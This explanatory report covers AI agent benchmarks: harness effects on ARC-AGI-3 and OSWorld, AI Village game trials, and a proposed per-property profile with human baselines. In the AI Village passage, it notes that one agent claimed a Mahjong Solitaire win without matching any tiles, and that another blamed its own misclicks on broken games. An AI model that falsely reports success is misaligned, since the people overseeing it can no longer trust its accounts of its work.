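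More reasoning effort hardly raised Astra's score when its earlier reasoning was retained, but when it wasn't, the score depended heavily on how much the model thought before each move. This fits OpenAI's account that the model was working out the same game again and again. Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only half that at low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

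At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But it cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which it regards as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The other harness measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings used in its own products, since that is how customers use them.

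The Decoder reports another disagreement, over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it did, the common harness was less neutral than it appeared.

The 99.9% came partly from the model, although The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes it to the harness. In the Standard harness, the hidden-game score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, and this 55-point gain came mainly from the model. Better memory, which contained no rules or hints about the games, then added about 36 points at the same reasoning effort. Astra needed that memory to reach 99.9%, but similar memory raised Sol, a weaker model, only to 38.3% on the public games.

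### Unfamiliar games that wait for the player

Other developers have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, all in November 2026. The list omits the harness used for each score, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came from a provider adapter. Smaller models still do badly. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

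At least one leading agent, Astra, can therefore now learn an unfamiliar game. It hadn't seen the hidden games, and ARC Prize had designed them to differ from the public ones. However, the format had been public for more than five months when Astra came out. In its technical report, ARC Prize warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitation games, and suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two ARC-AGI tests. Such practice would make the format familiar even if each game was new.

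The result has little bearing on software that changes without waiting for the agent. An ARC-AGI-3 agent receives the grid as text, so it doesn't have to read a screen. It has unlimited time to think, and its targets don't move before it clicks. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Most of Claude Opus 5's successes on Realtime-Bench disappeared when the tasks ran in real time, and better memory alone wouldn't have let it respond fast enough.

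### One model with two OSWorld scores

Claude Opus 5 scored 93.5% on OSWorld in the openJiuwen agent and 83.4% in Anthropic's own agent. The openJiuwen harness therefore eliminated about 60% of the failures with the same model. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* attributes the improvement to three mechanisms.

The first mechanism manages memory. The harness keeps only the last three screenshots in full, repeats the key facts of the task before every decision, and shows the model how many actions it has left and whether it has unsaved work. If the model keeps repeating a failed action, the harness eventually blocks it. The second is an inspection before the work starts, in which a read-only agent looks at the relevant files and programs, loads written advice about the software, and decides whether the task is possible. The third is a check after each action, in which the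 harness reports whether it delivered the click or keystroke and returns a new screenshot of the window.

The team switched off one mechanism at a time, on the groups of tasks where it expected the largest effect:

| Mechanism removed | Tasks | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory management, latest screenshot only | 93 using several applications | 83.2 | 77.1 |
| Memory management, all screenshots kept | The same 93 | 83.2 | 78.1 |
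| Inspection before acting | 50 in the operating system and GIMP | 50 | 47 |
| Checks after acting | 49 in Writer and GIMP | 49 | 47 |

Memory made the clearest difference. Work across several programs often means copying something from one window to another. If the agent keeps only one screenshot, it can no longer see the first window, and if it keeps them all, it has to search through outdated views. The two tasks lost without checks failed for other reasons, such as a grader's export script that produced no file. But removing the checks made the agent request the screen far more often and raised the estimated cost of the GIMP tasks by 57%.

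These mechanisms don't explain the whole difference between the two agents. Without memory management, the openJiuwen agent still scored 83% to 84% on tasks using several applications, compared with 76.8% for Anthropic's agent, so about half of its lead remained. Part of the rest may come from direct access to code, which Anthropic's leaderboard entry didn't have. The action limits also differed in practice. The openJiuwen agent was allowed 100 clicks, keystrokes and other interface actions, but its shell commands, file reading and requests to see the screen didn't count toward that limit.

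Some of the gain may also be specific to OSWorld. In one task, the agent had to copy files in "the current directory", meaning the folder open in the terminal, and it got this right with the written advice but wrong without it. The prompt contains about two dozen working rules, most of which the team added after seeing the agent fail. If those failures occurred on OSWorld tasks, the rules may help less elsewhere. The team ran each version only once, so differences of one or two tasks could be chance, but the gap of about 37 tasks between the complete agents is too large to be chance.

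### From AI Village to Pokémon

In 2025, general-purpose agents did very badly at games when they had only ordinary desktop tools. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes a week in AI Village, a project in which several agents work towards a common goal in public. Seven agents each got a Linux computer and a place in a group chat, and had three hours a day for five days to complete as many games as possible. They could choose any games they liked, but won none.

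GPT-5 spent most of the week on Minesweeper, apparently without seeing the board correctly, and about a day and a half on a scoresheet. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed a victory at Mahjong Solitaire although it hadn't matched any tiles. Claude Opus 4 did somewhat better, solving one Wordle-style puzzle and making a 256 tile in 2048, three doublings short of winning.

Memory did some harm as well as good. OpenAI's o3 carried over old notes about a spreadsheet that probably never existed, and spent almost all week searching for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games and abandoned most of them as broken after its own misclicks. The organisers had once told it to assume that such errors were its own fault. This helped for a while, but the agent lost the advice as it repeatedly condensed its notes.

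The Pokémon runs of that period looked much more impressive, partly because the agents had more help. Claude played Pokémon with tools made for the game, including one that found routes across the map. Binksmith adds that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could finish Pokémon Red with carefully built, game-specific software. Finding a route is a large part of playing Pokémon, so those runs didn't show that the models could finish the game by themselves.

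Newer models have managed without such aids. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, finished Pokémon FireRed with what Anthropic called a "minimal, vision-only harness", according to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, also finished FireRed from the screen image alone. Sol won a run of Slay the Spire and a randomised daily challenge in its sequel, using the mouse and keyboard through OpenAI's Codex.

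These are single successes that the developers chose to publicise, and FireRed is an old game with many walkthroughs. But the sequel to Slay the Spire came out after Sol's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised a guide to it. The AI Village result therefore no longer describes what general agents can do in slow games. However, FireRed and Slay the Spire give the player time to think, so they don't test the fast games in which agents lagged furthest behind people.

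### What a harness may supply

Critics argue that elaborate harnesses hide a model's missing ability, because part of the skill comes from the people who wrote the harness. ARC Prize published an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. ARC Prize therefore doesn't accept scores on those games as evidence of general intelligence, and lists entries built with special harnesses on a separate community leaderboard.

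ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such gains don't carry over to games the designers haven't seen. But neither game was among the three the researchers had worked on, so the example shows only that the harness helped in one new game and failed in another.

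People who defend harnesses argue that nobody uses a bare model. Customers buy a model with memory and tools, and a score for the whole product shows what it can do for them. A person playing ARC-AGI-3 remembers what they were thinking one move earlier, so deleting a model's reasoning after every action imposes a handicap that no human tester had. A harness can therefore make a model look less able than it is, as well as more able.

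ARC-AGI creator François Chollet, as quoted by Noqta, would prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them. This rule would allow retained reasoning but not a Pokémon route finder.

Some harnesses are harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. The models found the rules by themselves, but people had chosen the method. Claude Opus 4.8 played the public games first, and Fable 5 replayed those on which it scored below 80. Keeping the better of the two scores gave a result of 99%, whereas human testers had only one attempt. *Continual Harness*, by Karten, reports that Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% in ARC Prize's own test on the hidden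 games.

The objection to this method is weaker because Astra developed something similar without instructions. In its notes in the Standard harness, it recorded objects, rules and planned moves in its own compact notation. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote maze solvers and simulations of moving guards. ARC Prize expects useful general techniques to move from harnesses into models, just as prompts for step-by-step reasoning led to models trained to reason. The same happened in the Pokémon runs, where models released in 2026 no longer needed the route finder.

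The argument that harnesses hide missing ability is therefore strongest when applied to aids that contain part of the solution, and weak when applied to memory that works the same way in any task. But even with a legitimate harness, the score measures the model and harness together, so someone who runs Claude Opus 5 in a plainer harness shouldn't expect 93.5% on OSWorld.

A better harness may also raise the low scores in GameWorld and similar tests. Extra memory in GameWorld and a screen watcher on changing web pages brought little or no gain, but the models tested were much weaker than Astra, so these results don't show how much a better harness would help the strongest models in a moving game.

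## How general computer-use ability could be measured

A single score is an average over whatever tasks the suite contains. Suppose a suite has 90 tasks on a still screen and 10 on a moving one. An agent that completes 95% of the still tasks and none of the moving ones scores 85.5%. An agent that completes 85.5% of each kind gets the same score, although this second agent would be far more useful in software that keeps changing. The score also leaves out how long the agent took, what it cost and how much the harness contributed.

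Evaluators could measure general computer-use ability better by reporting a separate result for each property that matters and comparing it with people's results on the same tasks. They would also state the model, harness, step budget, and number of runs, and give both binary and partial scores.

### Why a larger average doesn't solve the problem

Averaging many benchmarks reduces the influence of any one suite's peculiarities, but not of an omission they all share. Treat an agent's score on suite *i* as a weighted sum of its abilities:

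score*ᵢ* = *w*ᵢ₁*a*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₘ*a*ₘ,

where *a*₁ might be reading a screen and *a*₂ reacting to a moving one. If *w*ᵢ₂ is zero in every suite, it is also zero in the average, however many suites go into it.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and a single component accounted for 90% of the variation. None of the tests involves operating software, so a model that couldn't use a mouse could still rank first on this apparent measure of general ability.

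The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader, combining dozens of benchmarks into one number. These include OSWorld, OSWorld 2.0 and BALROG, a collection of games. However, BALROG's games wait for the player's next move, and the screen moves between screenshot and action in only six of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks. Live control therefore has very little influence on the index. Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its field.

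### A profile with human baselines

The alternative is a profile that shows how an agent's results change with each property:

| Property | Versions to compare | What makes the human baseline fair |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | One job, and several linked jobs of the same kind | The same time limit and no extra practice |
| Changing screens | Paused and live | A key that lets people pause the program while they think |
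| Unfamiliar software | A well-known program, and a new one with the same functions | People who know the first program and have never seen the second |
| Unclear goals | A complete request, and one that lacks a necessary detail | The same chance to ask questions |

Several people should attempt each task, because one unusually good or bad participant can distort the human baseline. Testing beginners and experienced users separately would also help, since OSWorld's human score comes only from beginners.

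*OSExpert*, in which CoACT-1 did so badly, has part of this structure. Liu and colleagues divided its 113 tasks into 30 long workflows, 50 tasks in unfamiliar interfaces and 33 that require precise control. But the long workflows are in office programs and GIMP, while the unfamiliar interfaces are Tableau and an altered text editor, so a lower score in one group could just mean that its tasks are harder. Isolating the effect of one property requires changing that property while keeping the task the same. The paper's coauthors did the human reference runs, having designed the tasks and spent more than two hours learning each program.

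### One task in eight versions

Suppose the task is to book deliveries into free slots at a warehouse. The short version has one delivery, and the long version has five that must fit around each other. The familiar program is a shared spreadsheet. The unfamiliar one is a scheduling program written for the test. It has the same functions and takes about the same number of clicks, but it has a new layout and no manual. Other customers also keep taking slots. In the live version they take them while the agent thinks, and in the paused version the program stops until the agent acts.

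Combining these choices gives eight versions. The success rates below are invented to show how one would read the results:

| Program and length | Agent, paused | Agent, live | People, paused | People, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, short | 95% | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| Familiar, long | 50% | 5% | 80% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar, short | 85% | 45% | 80% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar, long | 30% | 2% | 60% | 50% |

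On the short task in the familiar program, the agent's score drops 45 points when the program runs live, while people's scores drop five. Since nothing else changed, the agent must be too slow or acting on outdated screenshots. Switching to the new program lowers the agent's score by ten points and people's by 15, so unfamiliar software doesn't initially hurt the agent more than it hurts people.

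Results for longer tasks need more careful interpretation, because five deliveries give the agent five chances to fail. If it had an independent 95% chance of success at each delivery, it would complete all five 77% of the time (0.95⁵). It does so only 50% of the time, so it probably loses track of earlier bookings or makes mistakes that cause later deliveries to fail. People complete all five 80% of the time, slightly more than this calculation predicts, perhaps because they notice and correct some errors.

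In the unfamiliar program, people's 80% success rate on the short task predicts 33% on the long one, but they reach 60%, evidently because they learn the program as they go. The agent's 85% on the short task predicts 44% on the long one, but it gets 30%, so it shows no sign of learning. Comparing results on the first and fifth deliveries would test for learning more directly.

OSWorld resembles the version in which the agent scores 95%, and a new action game resembles the one in which it scores 2%. The other six scores show why the agent failed, which can't be determined from those two alone. The 5% on the long live task in the familiar program adds little information by itself, because an agent that succeeds at half of the short live tasks would complete five in a row only about 3% of the time, even with a perfect memory.

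One warehouse task can't support general conclusions. With 100 different jobs in eight versions each, a model would make 800 attempts, and each property would divide them into two groups of 400. That is enough to detect a ten-point difference in success rate about four times in five. Each person should do only one version of a given job, because they would remember the answer if they repeated it. A smaller, separate test could cover unclear goals by removing a detail from the short paused tasks.

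### Counting time and wasted steps

The profile should also record how efficiently an agent works. For *OSWorld-Human*, two graduate students wrote down the shortest sequence of human actions for all 369 OSWorld tasks, checked each other's work and confirmed that the sequences passed the graders. Abhyankar and colleagues then gave agents less credit for taking longer routes:

efficiency score = average of *r* × (*h* / *a*),

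where *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *h* is the number of steps in the human sequence and *a* is the number the agent took. An agent that needs 12 steps for a six-step task earns half a point. The strictest version counts actions that a person could carry out from a single view of the screen, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter, as one step.

| Agent, 2025 | Success rate | Efficiency score | Strictest efficiency score |
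|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 23.7% | 14.3% |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 41.4% | 28.2% | 17.4% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 34.5% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

The paper's introduction compares a 42.5% success rate with a strictest score of 17.4%, but the figures come from different agents. UI-TARS-1.5 had the higher success rate, but Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 wasted fewer steps, which the ordinary leaderboard doesn't show.

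Counting steps is an imperfect substitute for measuring time, because one step can take two seconds or a minute. An agent that replaces 20 clicks with a single command also looks more efficient than any person. *cua-speedrun* (2026) therefore compares success, time and cost together on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and identifies the agents that no other agent beats on all three.

GPT-6 Astra takes a simulated 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, less than half the time a skilled person typically takes, but it missed more than a quarter of the available credit. OpenAI reports that on Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, Astra with an updated version of Codex finishes 1.9 times as fast as the earlier combination of Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of tasks an agent completes correctly within the time a person needs would be more useful to a buyer, since finishing quickly saves no work if the result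 is wrong.

### Tasks that users choose

Benchmark makers may pick tasks that differ from what people would ask for. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users supply the tasks. A user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop with one of more than 600 presets or their own files, and writes a request. Two anonymous agents attempt it on identical virtual machines, with at most 50 steps each. The user then picks the better agent or declares a tie, and marks each result as correct, partly correct or wrong.

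The study kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents, and converted them into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. The expected chance that agent A beats agent B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_B − *E*_A) / 400)).

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1,167 points, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 1,140 and UI-TARS-1.5 with 1,092. CoACT-1, the framework that could run code, was fifth with 1,043. Sonnet 4 should beat CoACT-1 about 67% of the time, according to the formula.

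CoACT-1 beat Sonnet 4 on OSWorld, about 60% to 43.9%, but did worse in the arena, where users judged 41.8% of its attempts correct, compared with 52.0% of Sonnet 4's. Sonnet 4 scored higher in the arena than on OSWorld, so the users' tasks were not simply harder for every agent. CoACT-1 received only 110 votes, but even the top of its 95% interval, about 51%, is well below its OSWorld score. It also had fewer steps in the arena than the 150 it used on OSWorld. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to its choice of tools. It often ran code when clicking would have been better, and the resulting errors didn't appear on the screen.

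The tasks also differed from OSWorld's. A language model compared 1,000 of the users' requests with OSWorld's tasks and rated only 20.7% of them as similar. The requests averaged only about 17 words, and many had no single right answer. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many, which suggests that a test with unclear goals should let agents ask questions.

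All 12 agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the ratings don't cover current models. The ratings are still good evidence that OSWorld overstated at least one agent's usefulness relative to competing agents.

### Tasks from professional work

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from projects that professionals had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. More than 250 experts helped build the benchmark, which has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Its current public tasks include laying out a circuit board in KiCad and computing legal fees from a billing register. Many graders first check a basic requirement, such as that a cutting tool won't collide with anything, and give no credit if the work fails. They then measure quality, such as how closely the finished surface matches the design.

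By the researchers' count, OSWorld covers five of the 55 fields, and 16 earlier benchmarks together miss 13. In June 2026, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, completed 24.0% of the public tasks. No agent completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks.

These are the leading results from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks. The times are the total running time divided by 122:

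| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 77 |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41.8% | 69.8% | 61 |

Only five tasks separate the first model from the fifth, so their order means little. The differences in time are much larger.

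Some of the rise since June comes from the change of tasks. On the previous set of 147 tasks, preserved on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page, Astra completed 34.2%, about eight points less than on the new set. OpenAI's launch post gives Astra's partial score on the previous set, 59.3%, without calling it partial, so a reader could easily think Astra completed most of the tasks.

The benchmark measures professional work better than interface use. A graphical program is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but Sun and colleagues found that agents often used typed commands instead. By their classification, about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. The leaderboard also has no human scores. The benchmark could supply the long, specialised tasks for a profile,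 but not the comparison between easy and hard conditions.

### What correlations between benchmarks can show

If computer use were one general skill, models that do well on desktop tasks should also do well on websites and in games. Rank correlation measures this. It is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks of many kinds and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

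These figures partly reflect progress over time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation even between tests that have little in common. To find out whether two tests depend on the same skill, researchers would have to compare models of similar age and general strength.

Few published results do this for desktop tasks. Computer Agent Arena also ranked its agents on OSWorld and two web benchmarks, but only four agents have scores on all three. The correlations calculated from their published ranks are 0.4 between OSWorld and WebVoyager and 0.8 between OSWorld and Online-Mind2Web. With so few agents, a single one can change the result substantially. For example, the correlation between the arena's rating and its OSWorld ranking is 0.9 for the five agents that appear in both, but adding CoACT-1 as a sixth lowers it to about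 0.4.

The evidence on games is even thinner. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component shared by all benchmarks and a much smaller second one that was only borderline significant. OSWorld (0.35) and a test based on the factory-building game Factorio (0.33) had positive weights on the second component, while some vision and mathematics tests had negative weights. Desktop tasks and Factorio may therefore share something beyond general ability. But agents in that test play the game by writing programs, so the shared skill is more likely to be carrying out long plans than controlling a moving screen.

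Ying and colleagues ranked seven models on casual games and found a correlation of 0.94 between that ranking and a general intelligence index from Artificial Analysis. They call the result preliminary because it covers so few models. They couldn't find a suitable comparison for the coordination their games require, since existing static benchmarks don't measure real-time control.

That result also shows why a strong correlation can mislead. The games and the index ranked the models almost identically, yet even the best model did far worse on the games than the median person. A correlation describes the order of the models, not how well any of them does. If OSWorld scores correlated strongly with game scores, models that did better on one would tend to do better on the other, but every model could still fail at games.

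Weak correlations are just as hard to interpret. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tested how well models learn the workings of small interactive environments. The models' scores correlated at 0.89 with a software-engineering benchmark but at only 0.26 with a mathematics competition, which fits the idea that interactive work requires distinct abilities. *APTBench* (2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between general tests and agent tests. But more knowledge is unlikely to make agents worse, and a small group of similar models can produce such correlations by chance.

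Unreliable scores also lower the correlation between two tests. If repeated runs of each test correlate at 0.8, two tests of exactly the same skill would be expected to correlate at only √(0.8 × 0.8), or 0.8. A low correlation is good evidence of separate skills only when many models are compared and both tests give stable results.

### Costs and objections

The most practical objection is cost. An attempt at a task in Agents' Last Exam costs $3 to $10 on average, according to Sun and colleagues. The 800 attempts in the design above would therefore cost $2,400 to $8,000 per model, though short tasks should be cheaper. If people received about $13 per attempt, as ARC Prize's testers did, 800 human attempts would cost about $10,400, but those results could be reused for every model. Building 100 jobs in matching programs, each with a live mode, would probably cost more than running them.

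Human judgement is cheap by comparison but noisy. An evaluation in Computer Agent Arena costs about $1.24, including 50 cents for the judge. Three people independently reviewed 100 runs, and their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was better and 0.78 on correctness, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Wang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the votes, the new ranking still correlated at 0.87 with the original, but altering 30% lowered the correlation to 0.61. Votes can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones, but not two that are nearly equal. The warehouse task avoids this problem because a program can check the bookings.

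Developers can also train models on any public test. Agents' Last Exam publishes only about a tenth of its tasks and plans to replace the public set roughly every six months. Even with hidden tasks, a test of unfamiliar software would need new programs each round, because a program is no longer unfamiliar once developers have trained models on it. AI GameStore has a model write new versions of popular games in about half an hour, which suggests that producing new programs is feasible, at least for simple software.

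Buyers may object that they don't need a general measure. Different models lead Snorkel AI's industry tests: Gemini 4 Argon in law with 46.0%, Muse Wonder in manufacturing with 27.8% and Grok 4.6 in finance with 25.1%. GLM 5.3 comes second in finance but 14th of 15 entries on Agents' Last Exam v1.1. A bank that chose its agent by that general ranking could pass over one of the better options for its work.

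This objection is right for a company with a fixed set of jobs, which will learn more from a trial on those jobs than from any profile. But the company can't use that trial to predict how the agent will perform if it replaces its software or moves the agent to a screen that changes by itself. A profile would at least indicate which of those changes calls for a new trial. Developers who claim that a model can use any program need the general measure more than buyers do, because no list of tested programs could establish that claim.
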